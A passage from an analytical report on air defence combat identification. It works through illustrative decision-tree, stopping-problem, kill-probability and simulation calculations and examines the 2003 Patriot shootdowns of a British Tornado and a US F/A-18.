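A low-flying aircraft may pass behind hills several times. In the first version of the machine, the crew treats each reappearance as a new aircraft. Wallen then adds a memory, so the crew can recognise an aircraft as "previously detected" and as a friend or a hostile "on previous pass". The crew may find the aircraft sooner because it knows where to look, and may decide sooner because it may skip some identification checks.

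Wallen shows that this memory adds no new transitions between the three states and concludes that it affects only the time spent in each. But skipping checks can also affect how often the crew is wrong. A crew that mistook a friend for a hostile and missed on the first pass may fire faster on the second without discovering the mistake.

The returning aircraft may also be a different one. Suppose the crew was 95 per cent sure that the first aircraft was hostile, and that 10 per cent of the other aircraft nearby are hostile. (These values are invented.) If there is a probability *c* that the crew is now looking at a different aircraft, the probability that it is hostile is

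0.95(1 − *c*) + 0.10*c*

This falls below the engagement threshold of 0.90 when *c* exceeds about 0.06, so the crew should fire on the old label alone only if it is at least 94 per cent sure that this is the same aircraft.

Early warning creates a similar risk, since a crew may attach a correct report of a hostile aircraft to the wrong one. Wallen warns that poor early warning may be worse than none. He compares a "direct" system, in which the crew must identify the aircraft for itself, with an "indirect" one, in which it can accept a label from the network without checking. At the time, doctrine did not allow the indirect system for short-range units, but the programme planned to study whether better communications could make the risk acceptable.

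In the indirect system, the crew stop reassessing the aircraft once they believe they have matched it to a report. The machine then has no route from "engagement" back to "decision", and recognising the aircraft as a friend no longer stops the engagement. The crew continue until they kill the aircraft or lose sight of it.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes how software for targets beyond the horizon can carry an identity over from one track to another. When a track breaks off and a new one appears, the software first checks whether the same object could have travelled from one to the other in the time available. It then compares the identification evidence. If the two tracks seem to match, the new one can inherit the old one's history, including its point of origin and presumed intent.

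Two tracks can also come so close together that the software can no longer distinguish them. In Farrell's example, the tracks of an adversary and a civilian cross. After they separate, the software should give both the same combined estimate, because either one could be the adversary. If later evidence shows that one is civilian, the other must be the adversary.

That deduction depends on the original labels. Suppose, with invented values, that one aircraft was hostile with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, independently of each other. If there is then an even chance that the two were mixed up, the probability becomes 0.50 for each. If the crew then learns for certain that one is civilian, the probability that the other is hostile rises only to 0.905, barely above the engagement threshold, because the original labels were uncertain.

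Some of the most informative evidence, such as a photograph, may arrive late. If two tracks crossed after the photograph was taken, a crew unaware of the crossing could attach the photograph to the wrong aircraft. Farrell's software therefore divides each track into segments and marks the periods when it could have confused one object with another. It attaches the photograph to the segment from when it was taken, then carries the identification forward, allowing for any later mix-up.

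### Holding fire to look again

Wallen's machine shows when a crew can wait, but not whether waiting is worthwhile. A decision tree can show this if it includes a third choice of holding fire, looking again and then deciding.

As in the earlier invented example, an aircraft is hostile with probability 0.8, destroying a friend is a loss of 9, letting a hostile through is a loss of 1, and using missiles adds no loss. Here, however, every missile destroys its target. Shooting immediately has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.80, and never shooting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

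The crew could instead wait for a report from an observer who, as in Ralston's hypothetical table, correctly recognises half of all friends and half of all hostiles. The first step is to multiply the probability of each identity by the probability of each report given that identity. For example, the probability that an aircraft is hostile and is reported as hostile is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

| Report | Aircraft is hostile | Aircraft is friendly | Posterior | Better choice | Contribution to expected cost |
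|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 | Shoot | 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 |
| Cannot identify | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.80 | Hold | 0.32 |
| Friend | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.44 | Hold | 0.08 |

*The second and third columns give the probability of the report and the identity together.*

The contributions add up to 0.58, so the look reduces the expected loss by 0.22. The whole reduction comes from the "hostile" report, the only one that leads the crew to shoot. Shooting after that report reduces the expected loss from hostiles by 0.40 but adds 0.18 from destroying friends.

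The calculation so far assumes that waiting is safe. Let *q* be the probability that a hostile aircraft releases its weapon during the delay. A later shot cannot undo the harm, so the crew can now prevent only a share 1 − *q* of the 0.40. The expected cost of waiting becomes

0.80 − 0.40(1 − *q*) + 0.18 = 0.58 + 0.40*q*

This equals 0.80, the loss from never shooting, when *q* is 0.55. Waiting for the report is worthwhile as long as the chance of release is below 0.55.

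Bayes' rule gives the same limit. If many hostiles would have attacked by now, an aircraft that has not attacked is less likely to be hostile. A "hostile" report alone would raise the odds to 20, but the lack of an attack multiplies them by 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.55 the odds are 9, which is the engagement threshold. If *q* is higher, even a "hostile" report would not justify shooting, so the look could not change the crew's decision.

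The limit is this high partly because the crew would otherwise have held fire and let the hostile through. A crew that would otherwise have fired at once risks more by waiting.

| Probability of hostile | Better choice without a look | Its expected cost | Expected cost with a safe look | Chance of release at which looking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Hold | 0.60 | 0.60 | Never worthwhile |
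| 0.70 | Hold | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | Hold | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | Either | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | Shoot | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | Shoot | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

*Calculated from the invented costs above and Ralston's hypothetical visual sensor.*

At a probability of 0.60, no report could raise the crew's estimate above the threshold, so another look is worth nothing. At 0.90, the crew should wait even if a hostile would probably attack in the meantime. At 0.95, it should wait only if the chance of an attack is below 0.15. A small difference in the estimate can therefore change whether the crew should wait for another look.

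If the network's label is 95 per cent reliable and the crew can look at the aircraft without delaying its shot, looking cuts the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.32. A crew in Wallen's indirect system may miss this reduction if it never reassesses the label.

A lower kill probability would reduce the savings but leave the limits unchanged, if missiles are free and the delay does not affect accuracy. In practice, waiting may leave too little time for a second shot after a miss. It may also provide a better look, because the aircraft is closer. Ralston leaves changes in sensor performance over time to future research, so his method does not show how much better a later look would be.

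### When to stop looking

If the observer cannot identify the aircraft, the crew must choose again between shooting, holding fire for good and taking another look. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, because at each step the decision-maker can either act or accept the risk of waiting for more information. If the number of looks is limited, the analyst can solve the problem by folding the tree back from the last look.

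Suppose the crew in the earlier example has time for two looks, and a hostile aircraft that has not yet attacked has a one-in-four chance of releasing its weapon during each. The analyst starts with the second look, which is worthwhile only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile just beforehand is between about 0.71 and 0.93. The crew should hold fire for good if the probability is below that range and shoot if it is above.

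The analyst then works out what the crew should do after each possible first report, if the aircraft has not attacked:

- "Hostile" gives a probability of 0.94, so the crew should shoot.
- "Cannot identify" gives a probability of 0.75, so the crew should look again.
- "Friend" gives a probability of 0.38, so the crew should hold fire.

If the observer cannot identify the aircraft, the probability that it is hostile falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The report itself is neutral, but the probability falls because a hostile might have attacked by then. These rules give an expected cost of 0.66, compared with 0.68 if the crew has only one look. The second look adds little because it is useful only after an inconclusive report, and by then more hostiles have attacked.

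If waiting is safe, another look is worthwhile in the range from about 0.64 to 0.98. This range narrows towards the engagement threshold of 0.90 as the chance of an attack rises, and disappears when the chance of an attack reaches 0.80.

These results assume that the two looks are independent. As with repeated IFF queries, a second attempt adds little if the cause of the first failure, such as haze, is still there. Another look is more useful if something has changed, for example if the aircraft has turned or come out of cloud.

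Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016) analysed a related stopping problem, in which a searcher receives unreliable intelligence about a target hidden in one of several places. The searcher can attack the place that seems most likely or wait for more reports. Attacking the wrong place carries a penalty, but waiting too long may allow the target to carry out its plot or disappear. Their searcher knows that a target exists, whereas an air defence crew may face no enemy at all, so the crew may be right never to fire.

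### Markov decision models

In the stopping examples, the crew has only one way to look. A real crew may have several sensors, and using one may affect what the enemy does next. A Markov decision process can include both the choice of sensor and its effect on the enemy. It consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the present state came about.

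Wallen's machine also has states and transitions, but it has no costs, and its rules determine what the crew does. In a Markov decision process, the analyst instead looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the best expected total over time.

The crew cannot see the aircraft's true identity, so the model has to be partially observable. This version adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each in every state, much like Ralston's performance matrices. The crew chooses its actions based on its current probabilities for the states, which it updates with Bayes' rule after each observation.

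In *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, Cassandra suggests using POMDPs to identify approaching aircraft. The state would include the aircraft's type, altitude and side. The actions would include using active or passive radar, sending up interceptors and launching missiles. Active radar provides more accurate information but reveals the defender's position, while passive radar is safer but leads to more identification errors. If the state also includes how visible the defender is to the enemy, the best policy can weigh the risk of exposure against the value of more accurate information. The survey does not solve an example.

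A full model needs a lot of data. In an invented example, a model that distinguishes eight aircraft types, ten altitude bands, two sides and three levels of visibility has 480 states and, with four actions, more than 900,000 transition probabilities. Many would be zero or follow from simple rules, but someone would still have to estimate, for example, how often an enemy who detects the radar turns away. Ralston's four-sensor example, by comparison, needs only 22 sensor probabilities.

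Cassandra notes that finding the best policy for a general partially observable model is computationally intractable, so analysts use approximations or exploit special features of the problem. The Markov assumption may also fail, because a pilot who received a radio warning two minutes ago may behave differently from one who did not, even if their aircraft are now in the same place. The analyst can add the warning to the state, but this makes the model even larger.

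*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) uses a Markov decision process to divide limited air defence firepower among several incoming threats. The commander fires in rounds and receives feedback after each one before allocating the next. Threats respond differently to fire, so an extra shot does more good against some than against others. The study considers three goals: minimising the average time to clear all the threats, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and completing as many effective assignments as possible before the deadline.

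The uncertainty in that model is whether a shot will neutralise a threat, so the model begins after the crew has decided that the targets are hostile. Adding an unidentified aircraft would require a penalty for destroying a friendly one and probabilities for what the sensors might show. The commander would also have to decide whether to use a round to fire at the aircraft or to look at it again, while the known threats came closer.

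## Hit or miss: kill probability and simulation of the full engagement

The examples so far treat the kill probability *k* as a known number, usually 0.7. In practice, analysts have to estimate it, and it changes with range, the type of target and what the target's pilot does after the launch. A crew can also fire more than one missile, which raises the chance of a kill whether the aircraft is an enemy or a friend.

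### What the number measures

A single-shot kill probability applies only to a particular weapon, target and set of conditions. Washburn (2000), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, builds it from two parts. One is the spread of distances by which shots miss the target. The other is the damage function *D*(*r*), the probability that a weapon kills if it misses by a distance *r*. Averaging the damage function over all possible misses gives the kill probability:

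*k* = ∬ *D*(*r*) *f*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the probability density of the target's position relative to the weapon. In the simplest case, the weapon kills everything within a lethal radius *R* and nothing outside it. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the target, with the same spread in every direction, the integral reduces to

*k* = 1 − 0.5^(*R*²/CEP²)

Circular error probable (CEP) is the distance within which half the shots fall. Suppose, with invented values, that the lethal radius is 10.5 metres and the CEP is 8 metres. The kill probability is then 0.70. If a hard turn by the target doubles the CEP to 16 metres, the kill probability drops to 0.26.

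Washburn assumes that each shot either destroys the target or leaves it unharmed. He concedes that this is often unrealistic, but says that practically all analysis rests on it. The decision tree similarly treats every hit as a kill.

An analyst also has to know which failures a published kill probability covers. If a launched missile kills its target 70 per cent of the time but the launcher fails on 10 per cent of attempts, the chance of a kill per attempt is 63 per cent. Using 70 per cent in the tree would overstate the effect of a decision to shoot.

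Live tests are expensive, so an estimate of kill probability may rest on only a few. Appendix 8 of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) explains that the range of plausible values narrows as the number of tests grows. Seven kills in ten tests give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.93, while 70 kills in 100 tests give one of about 0.60 to 0.79.

More tests do not help if the enemy behaves differently from the test targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles that were so poorly built that they swerved unintentionally and shed pieces of their boosters. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) puts Patriot's kill probability against them at 0.09 to 0.25 and possibly lower, far below the original estimates. Those figures do not apply to aircraft, but they show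 how much performance in war can differ from engineering estimates and tests.

### Ten million simulated launches

Researchers can simulate many more launches than they can carry out on a test range. *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10 million launches of a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which took about 40 days of computing. Each run used a different combination of conditions, such as the two aircraft's speeds and heights and the distance between them, and recorded how close the missile came to its target. A model of the warhead, which scatters 1,909 steel balls, converted this miss distance into a kill probability.

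The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the kill probability directly from the flight conditions, fast enough for a cockpit display. On simulated launches held back from training, its predictions were off by 2.33 percentage points on average, compared with 5.04 for boosted trees and 11.52 for a polynomial formula. The network's root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 7.2 points, so some predictions were off by much more than the average.

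These errors measure how well the network reproduces the simulator. The researchers had no live firings to compare it with, and they call for further empirical validation.

The result also depends on how the target's pilot reacts, which the attacker cannot know in advance. With the help of military experts, the researchers assumed that the pilot turns directly away from the attacker after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds, with small random variations. They chose a capable opponent to avoid underestimating the target's chance of escape. For a friendly aircraft, the same assumption could understate the risk, because a pilot who does not expect an attack may be easier to hit than the display suggests.

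The model does not include the target's identity, so a high kill probability on the display means only that the missile would probably destroy the aircraft.

### Two missiles at once, or one at a time

Firing several missiles together is called a salvo. If each of *n* missiles misses with probability 1 − *k*, independently of the others, they all miss with probability (1 − *k*)^*n*. The chance that at least one kills is therefore

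1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*

At *k* = 0.7, one missile kills 70 per cent of targets, two kill 91 per cent and three kill 97.3 per cent. Each extra missile adds less, because it matters only if all the others miss. At *k* = 0.25, the top of Wilkening's range for Patriot in 1991, a crew would have to fire nine independent missiles to exceed 91 per cent.

The alternative, known as shoot-look-shoot, is to fire one missile, see whether it worked and fire again only after a miss. At *k* = 0.7, it also kills 91 per cent of targets, but it uses 1.3 missiles on average because the crew needs a second one only 30 per cent of the time. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) opens with an example in which each missile has a kill probability of 0.9. Both methods then kill 99 per cent of targets, but shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 1.1 missiles instead of 2.

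A crew that is unsure of its target gains something else from the pause, because it may discover that the aircraft is friendly. Suppose that the target is a friend and that, after a miss, the crew sees its error half the time. The first missile kills the friend with probability 0.7. The second does so only if the first misses, the crew does not see its error and the second missile hits:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.805

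Two missiles fired at once would have destroyed the friendly aircraft with probability 0.91. The increase over a single missile is modest because one missile would usually have been enough.

Looking between shots also takes time. In an invented example, an aircraft approaches at 250 metres per second and can release its weapons 40 kilometres from its target. The missile battery beside the target fires missiles that fly at 1,000 metres per second, and its crew needs ten seconds to judge the result of a shot. If the crew fires two missiles together, it can wait until the aircraft is 50 kilometres away. If it wants time to look and then fire a second missile, it must fire the first when the aircraft is about 66 kilometres away, roughly a minute earlier.

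The crew could use that minute to identify the aircraft before firing any missiles. Suppose the crew waits for a report from the observer in Ralston's hypothetical table, holds fire if the report is "friend", and otherwise fires two missiles together.

| Method | Chance of killing a hostile | Chance of killing a friend | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Two missiles at once | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
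| Shoot-look-shoot | 0.91 | 0.805 | 0.45 |
| Look first, then two at once | 0.82 | 0.455 | 0.38 |

*Calculated for an aircraft that is hostile with probability 0.95, with the invented values C_F = 9, C_H = 1, k = 0.7 and free missiles.*

Looking first has the lowest expected cost, even though the observer sometimes mistakes a hostile for a friend and the crew then lets it through. The crew has a one-in-two chance of recognising a friend whether it looks before or after the first shot, but a look afterwards comes too late for the 70 per cent of friends that the first missile hits. If missiles were scarce, that would count in favour of shoot-look-shoot.

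According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), whether a crew can use shoot-look-shoot depends on the circumstances of the engagement and on how quickly and accurately the defenders can assess the first shot. Against ballistic missiles, a second layer of defence can provide the second shot. 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* describes how a long-range system in South Korea could intercept early enough for Patriot crews to see the result before firing.

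### When the crew misjudges the first shot

The calculation of 91 per cent assumes that the crew can always tell a hit from a miss. Glazebrook and Washburn also consider looks that can be wrong, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the target is still flying. Suppose the crew's assessment is "destroyed" for 90 per cent of destroyed aircraft and for 20 per cent of survivors. (These values are invented.) After one shot at *k* = 0.7, the aircraft survives with probability 0.3. If the crew then judges it destroyed, the probability that it is still flying is

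(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06/0.69

or about 0.09. If the crew fires again only when it thinks the aircraft has survived, the overall chance of a kill is 0.868, down from 0.91.

A near miss can also change the target. Wilkening points out that a shot may knock it off course or alter its signature, making the next shot more or less likely to succeed. A near miss may also make identification harder, because fragments could damage a friendly aircraft's transponder and remove the evidence most likely to prevent a second shot.

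With several targets, looking between shots also helps the crew decide where to aim next. Glazebrook and Washburn give an example with two different missiles and two targets. The first missile is certain to kill target 1 and has a 0.9 chance of killing target 2. The second has a 0.9 chance of killing target 1 but cannot kill target 2. If the crew begins with the most certain shot, firing the first missile at target 1, it kills that target but cannot kill the other. It does better to fire the second missile at target 1, look, and then fire the first at target 1 if it survived or at target 2 if it didn't. This kills 1.81 targets on average.

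### Failures that extra missiles cannot repair

The salvo formula multiplies together each missile's chance of missing, so it is wrong if a single cause can make several missiles miss. Washburn gives the example of a misaligned aiming system, whose shots land in a tight group in the wrong place. Suppose the alignment is good in half of all engagements, giving each missile a kill probability of 0.9, and poor in the other half, giving each 0.5. The average kill probability is still 0.7, but two missiles kill only 87 per cent of targets, because when the first misses, the alignment is probably poor and the second is more likely to miss too.

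Some failures stop every shot. Wilkening puts them in a separate factor, the probability that the defence detects, tracks and correctly classifies the target:

P(kill) = P(track) × [1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*]

If P(track) is 0.9 and *k* is 0.7, two missiles kill 82 per cent of targets, three kill 88 per cent, and no number of missiles can kill more than 90 per cent.

The classification error Wilkening considers is mistaking a warhead for a decoy. The equivalent for aircraft is labelling a hostile as a friend, in which case the crew doesn't fire and the size of its salvo is irrelevant. If the crew instead labels a friend as hostile, each extra missile raises the chance of killing it, from 0.70 with one missile to 0.91 with two and 0.973 with three.

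### Simulating the whole sequence

*Probability Modelling of Air Defence Procedures* (Stary, 2026) covers the full engagement, from the first radar detection to the destruction of the target. Vadim Stary, of the University of Defence in the Czech Republic, uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats an uncertain process many times, drawing the outcome of each event at random, and counts the results.

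His model has ten steps, and each can begin only if the steps it depends on have succeeded. The sequence splits into two branches at the seventh step, because the defence can send a fighter or use a ground-based missile unit, and the branches rejoin when the engagement begins.

Stary applies the model to three scenarios. In a standard interception in clear weather, the defence destroys the target in 89.73 per cent of cases. In a saturated attack by many targets, it does so in 45.30 per cent of cases, although the model still follows one target at a time and represents the pressure through lower probabilities at most steps. When the attackers use stealth and electronic jamming, the figure is 6.38 per cent. Stary stresses that the inputs are illustrative because real performance data are sensitive, so the results do not describe any actual defence.

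### Recalculating the results

The published inputs can be multiplied by hand, as the table shows for the saturated attack. The last column is a recalculation and does not appear in Stary's paper.

| Step | Chance of success at this step | Stary's running total | Plain chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the aircraft | 0.95 | 95.00% | 95.0% |
| Assign a track number | 0.95 | 90.27% | 90.3% |
| Identify it correctly | 0.95 | 85.76% | 85.8% |
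| Produce a hostile track | 0.95 | 81.47% | 81.5% |
| Assign a weapon | 0.95 | 77.40% | 77.4% |
| Unit is ready | 0.95 | 73.53% | 73.5% |
| Fighter flies out, or missile unit tracks | 1.00 | 73.53% | 73.5% |
| Begin the engagement | 0.95 | 51.36% | 69.9% |
| Guide the missile | 0.90 | 46.22% | 62.9% |
| Destroy the target | 0.98 | 45.30% | 61.6% |

The two totals agree until the engagement begins. At that step, a chance of 0.95 should reduce 73.5 per cent to 69.9 per cent, but the published figure is 51.36 per cent. It is possible to reproduce that figure exactly by multiplying the totals for the fighter and missile branches together:

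0.7353 × 0.7353 × 0.95 = 0.5136

The same multiplication reproduces the published figures in the other two scenarios. It counts the first six steps twice, as if the defence had to detect and identify the aircraft once for the fighter and again, independently, for the missile unit. But both branches depend on the same detection and identification, so those steps should count only once, even if an engagement required both weapons.

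The fighter and the missile unit are also meant to be alternatives, so a second option should not make success less likely. With the published arithmetic, however, giving up the fighters would raise the defence's chance of success in the saturated attack from 45 to 62 per cent.

| Scenario | Stary's advance estimate | Published result | Plain chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interception | Above 80% | 89.73% | 91.9% |
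| Saturated attack | Above 50% | 45.30% | 61.6% |
| Stealth and jamming | About 15% | 6.38% | 17.6% |

*The last column is recalculated from Stary's inputs.*

In the saturated and jamming scenarios, the plain chain is closer to what Stary expected. For the standard interception, his inputs list one attempt at each step, but the published totals require two attempts at detection, identification and unit readiness. The 91.9 per cent in the table includes these second attempts. With one attempt at each step, the plain chain gives 84 per cent.

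Stary checked his software on single events, simple chains and simple sets of parallel alternatives, and it gave the right answers. None of the listed tests had two branches that split from a shared chain and then rejoined, the arrangement where the discrepancy appears. He attributes the sharp drop at this step to a bottleneck where the branches converge, and concludes that success depends mainly on redundancy in the early steps. In the plain chain, early failures still reduce the final result, but there is no such bottleneck.

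Both calculations treat the steps as independent, except that each step requires the earlier ones to succeed. Stary acknowledges that one cause, such as jamming, could affect detection, tracking and guidance together. In a chain, a shared cause could make the true probability of success higher than the calculated one. If detection succeeds with probability 0.8 and guidance with 0.6, both succeed with probability 0.48 when they are independent. If guidance works only when detection does, the probability is 0.60. Shared causes have the opposite effect on a salvo, where only one missile has to succeed.

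### The missing outcome

Correcting the arithmetic would not make the model suitable for choosing a firing rule, because it has no outcome in which the defence destroys a friendly aircraft. If the identification step fails, the sequence stops and the target survives, so misidentification only lowers the success rate. A defence that called every aircraft hostile would never fail at this step, and its success rate in the saturated attack would rise from 62 to 65 per cent.

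Adding friendly aircraft shows how much this omission matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and friends labelled hostile go through the remaining steps with the same probabilities as hostile aircraft. With the plain chain for the saturated attack, the defence destroys about 62 of the 100 hostile aircraft. The number of friends it destroys depends on how often it labels a friend hostile, which the model does not include.

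| Friends labelled hostile | Hostiles destroyed | Friends destroyed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 | 6 | 91 |
| 5% | 62 | 29 | 301 |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Calculated from Stary's illustrative inputs and invented values for the friends. Destroying a friend costs 9 and letting a hostile through costs 1; missiles are free.*

The success rate against hostiles is the same in the first two rows, but firing is slightly better than never firing in one and three times as bad in the other. The two options are equally good when the defence labels about 1.2 per cent of friends as hostile. A model that gives only the number of enemies destroyed cannot distinguish between the two rows.

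### What a simulation has to count

To help a commander choose a firing rule, a simulation must include friendly, neutral and civil aircraft in realistic proportions. It must count shots and kills by each aircraft's true identity, not the crew's label. It must also follow missiles after launch, as a simulation based on Wallen's state machine must.

The simulation should also record whether the defence destroyed each bomber before or after it released its weapons. Monte Carlo methods are useful when events interact, for example when a crew busy with one aircraft has less time to identify the next, or when a second look leaves less time for a second shot. If the probabilities in the chain are fixed, they can simply be multiplied.

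The analyst should then run the same traffic under several rules, including one under which the crew never fires, and repeat the comparison with different error rates and kill probabilities. If varying an input within its plausible range changes which rule is best, the analyst needs better data on that input. For the defence in the last table, the first priority would be to find out whether the crew mislabels more or less than 1.2 per cent of friends.

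Estimating the rate of rare errors also requires very long simulations. Suppose a rule causes the defence to destroy one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft that fly past. A simulation of 10,000 friendly flights would have a 37 per cent chance of showing no such loss. To estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent, the analyst would need to simulate about a million flights.

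## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: errors in automated classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They fired after the system wrongly reported an anti-radiation missile in the first case and a ballistic missile in the second.

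### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The shoot-or-hold node is the same in both, but if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

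John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where much more traffic could be mistaken for a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because an operator cannot work through each step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available.

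### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed a symbol for one heading straight towards the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world.

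The crew's main check was IFF. The battery interrogated the track and got no reply. The battery had working equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, but no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission.

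The lack of an IFF reply added little evidence beyond the missile symbol on the screen, because the software already used it as one of its criteria. A crew that treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate signs of a missile would have counted the same evidence twice.

Other units might have known what the aircraft was, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew was operating autonomously, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

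The board put the time for the decision at about one minute. FlightGlobal (2004) gives less than a minute and adds that the newly trained crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and engaged the Tornado at a range of 25 kilometres. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. None of the three sources defines when the interval starts and ends, so the figures may measure different things.

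Waiting to fire would probably have saved the aircraft. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would have reclassified it. But the crew had a strong reason not to wait, because it expected a missile to hit its own radar.

### How a missile label changes the tree

A crew that accepts the label "incoming missile" removes the possibility of a friendly aircraft from the basic tree, because a missile carries no friendly pilot. The probability *p* becomes 1, and firing has the lower expected cost unless the shot is very expensive or very unlikely to work. The correct tree includes a branch for the case where the label is wrong and the target may be a friendly aircraft.

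The missile label also raises *C_H*, which measures how bad it is to let a hostile through. An anti-radiation missile threatens the crew's own radar, and commanders in 2003 feared that Iraqi ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads. With the earlier invented values of 9 for destroying a friend and 1 for letting a hostile aircraft through, the engagement threshold is 0.90. If letting a missile through is as bad as destroying a friend, *C_H* is also 9 and the threshold drops to 0.50. The crew also has less time and may not be able to look again.

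A lower threshold for firing can be reasonable against missiles, but the crew still needs to know how often the missile label is right. Suppose, with invented values, that 10,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every real anti-radiation missile. Broad criteria catch 99 per cent of the missiles and mislabel one friendly aircraft in 1,000. About ten friendly aircraft are then labelled as missiles for each real missile, so the label is right only 9 per cent of the time. Narrower criteria catch 90 per cent of the missiles but mislabel only one friendly aircraft in 100,000, so the label is right 90 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.50, the crew should hold fire under the broad criteria and shoot under the narrower ones.

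The software's criteria also determined which rules of engagement applied. The Patriot force had no air defence role, but its self-defence rules allowed the crew to fire once the software had classified the Tornado as a missile. The restrictions on firing at aircraft did not protect the Tornado because the crew believed it was a missile.

### Where the British and American findings differ

US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command officials said that a transponder failure had caused the misidentification. The investigators found no negligence and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

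| Issue | British board of inquiry | US Central Command | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Undetected fault on the Tornado; no Mode 1 codes at the battery | Transponder failure on the Tornado | Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war as a whole |
| Classification criteria | Too broad for the known threat from Iraq | – | Software a poor match for the conditions |
| Rules of engagement | Crew followed them, but they were not robust enough | Crew followed them | – |
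| Training | Stressed speed and trust in the system, not false alarms | – | Operators learned to trust the software |
| Communications | Missing equipment left the crew without a wider air picture | – | Weak links and poor sharing of tracks |

*A dash marks an issue that the published summary does not address. The Defense Science Board's findings cover all the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of the war.*

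Both investigations accepted that the crew had obeyed the rules. Central Command took this as support for its finding that the crew was not at fault. The British board also concluded that rules allowing such a shot had contributed to the accident. It criticised the British side for giving aircrew misleading instructions about flying without IFF, and found that whoever wrote the approach procedures had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

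The Defense Science Board also considered problems well beyond one broken transponder, so the disagreement is not simply between two countries. Its members noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and they were puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

The British board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, but the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault was confined to Mode 4. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

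### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident.

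As with repeated IFF queries, matching reports justify that confidence only if their errors would have different causes. If the same radar interference caused errors at both batteries, the second report provided no additional evidence.

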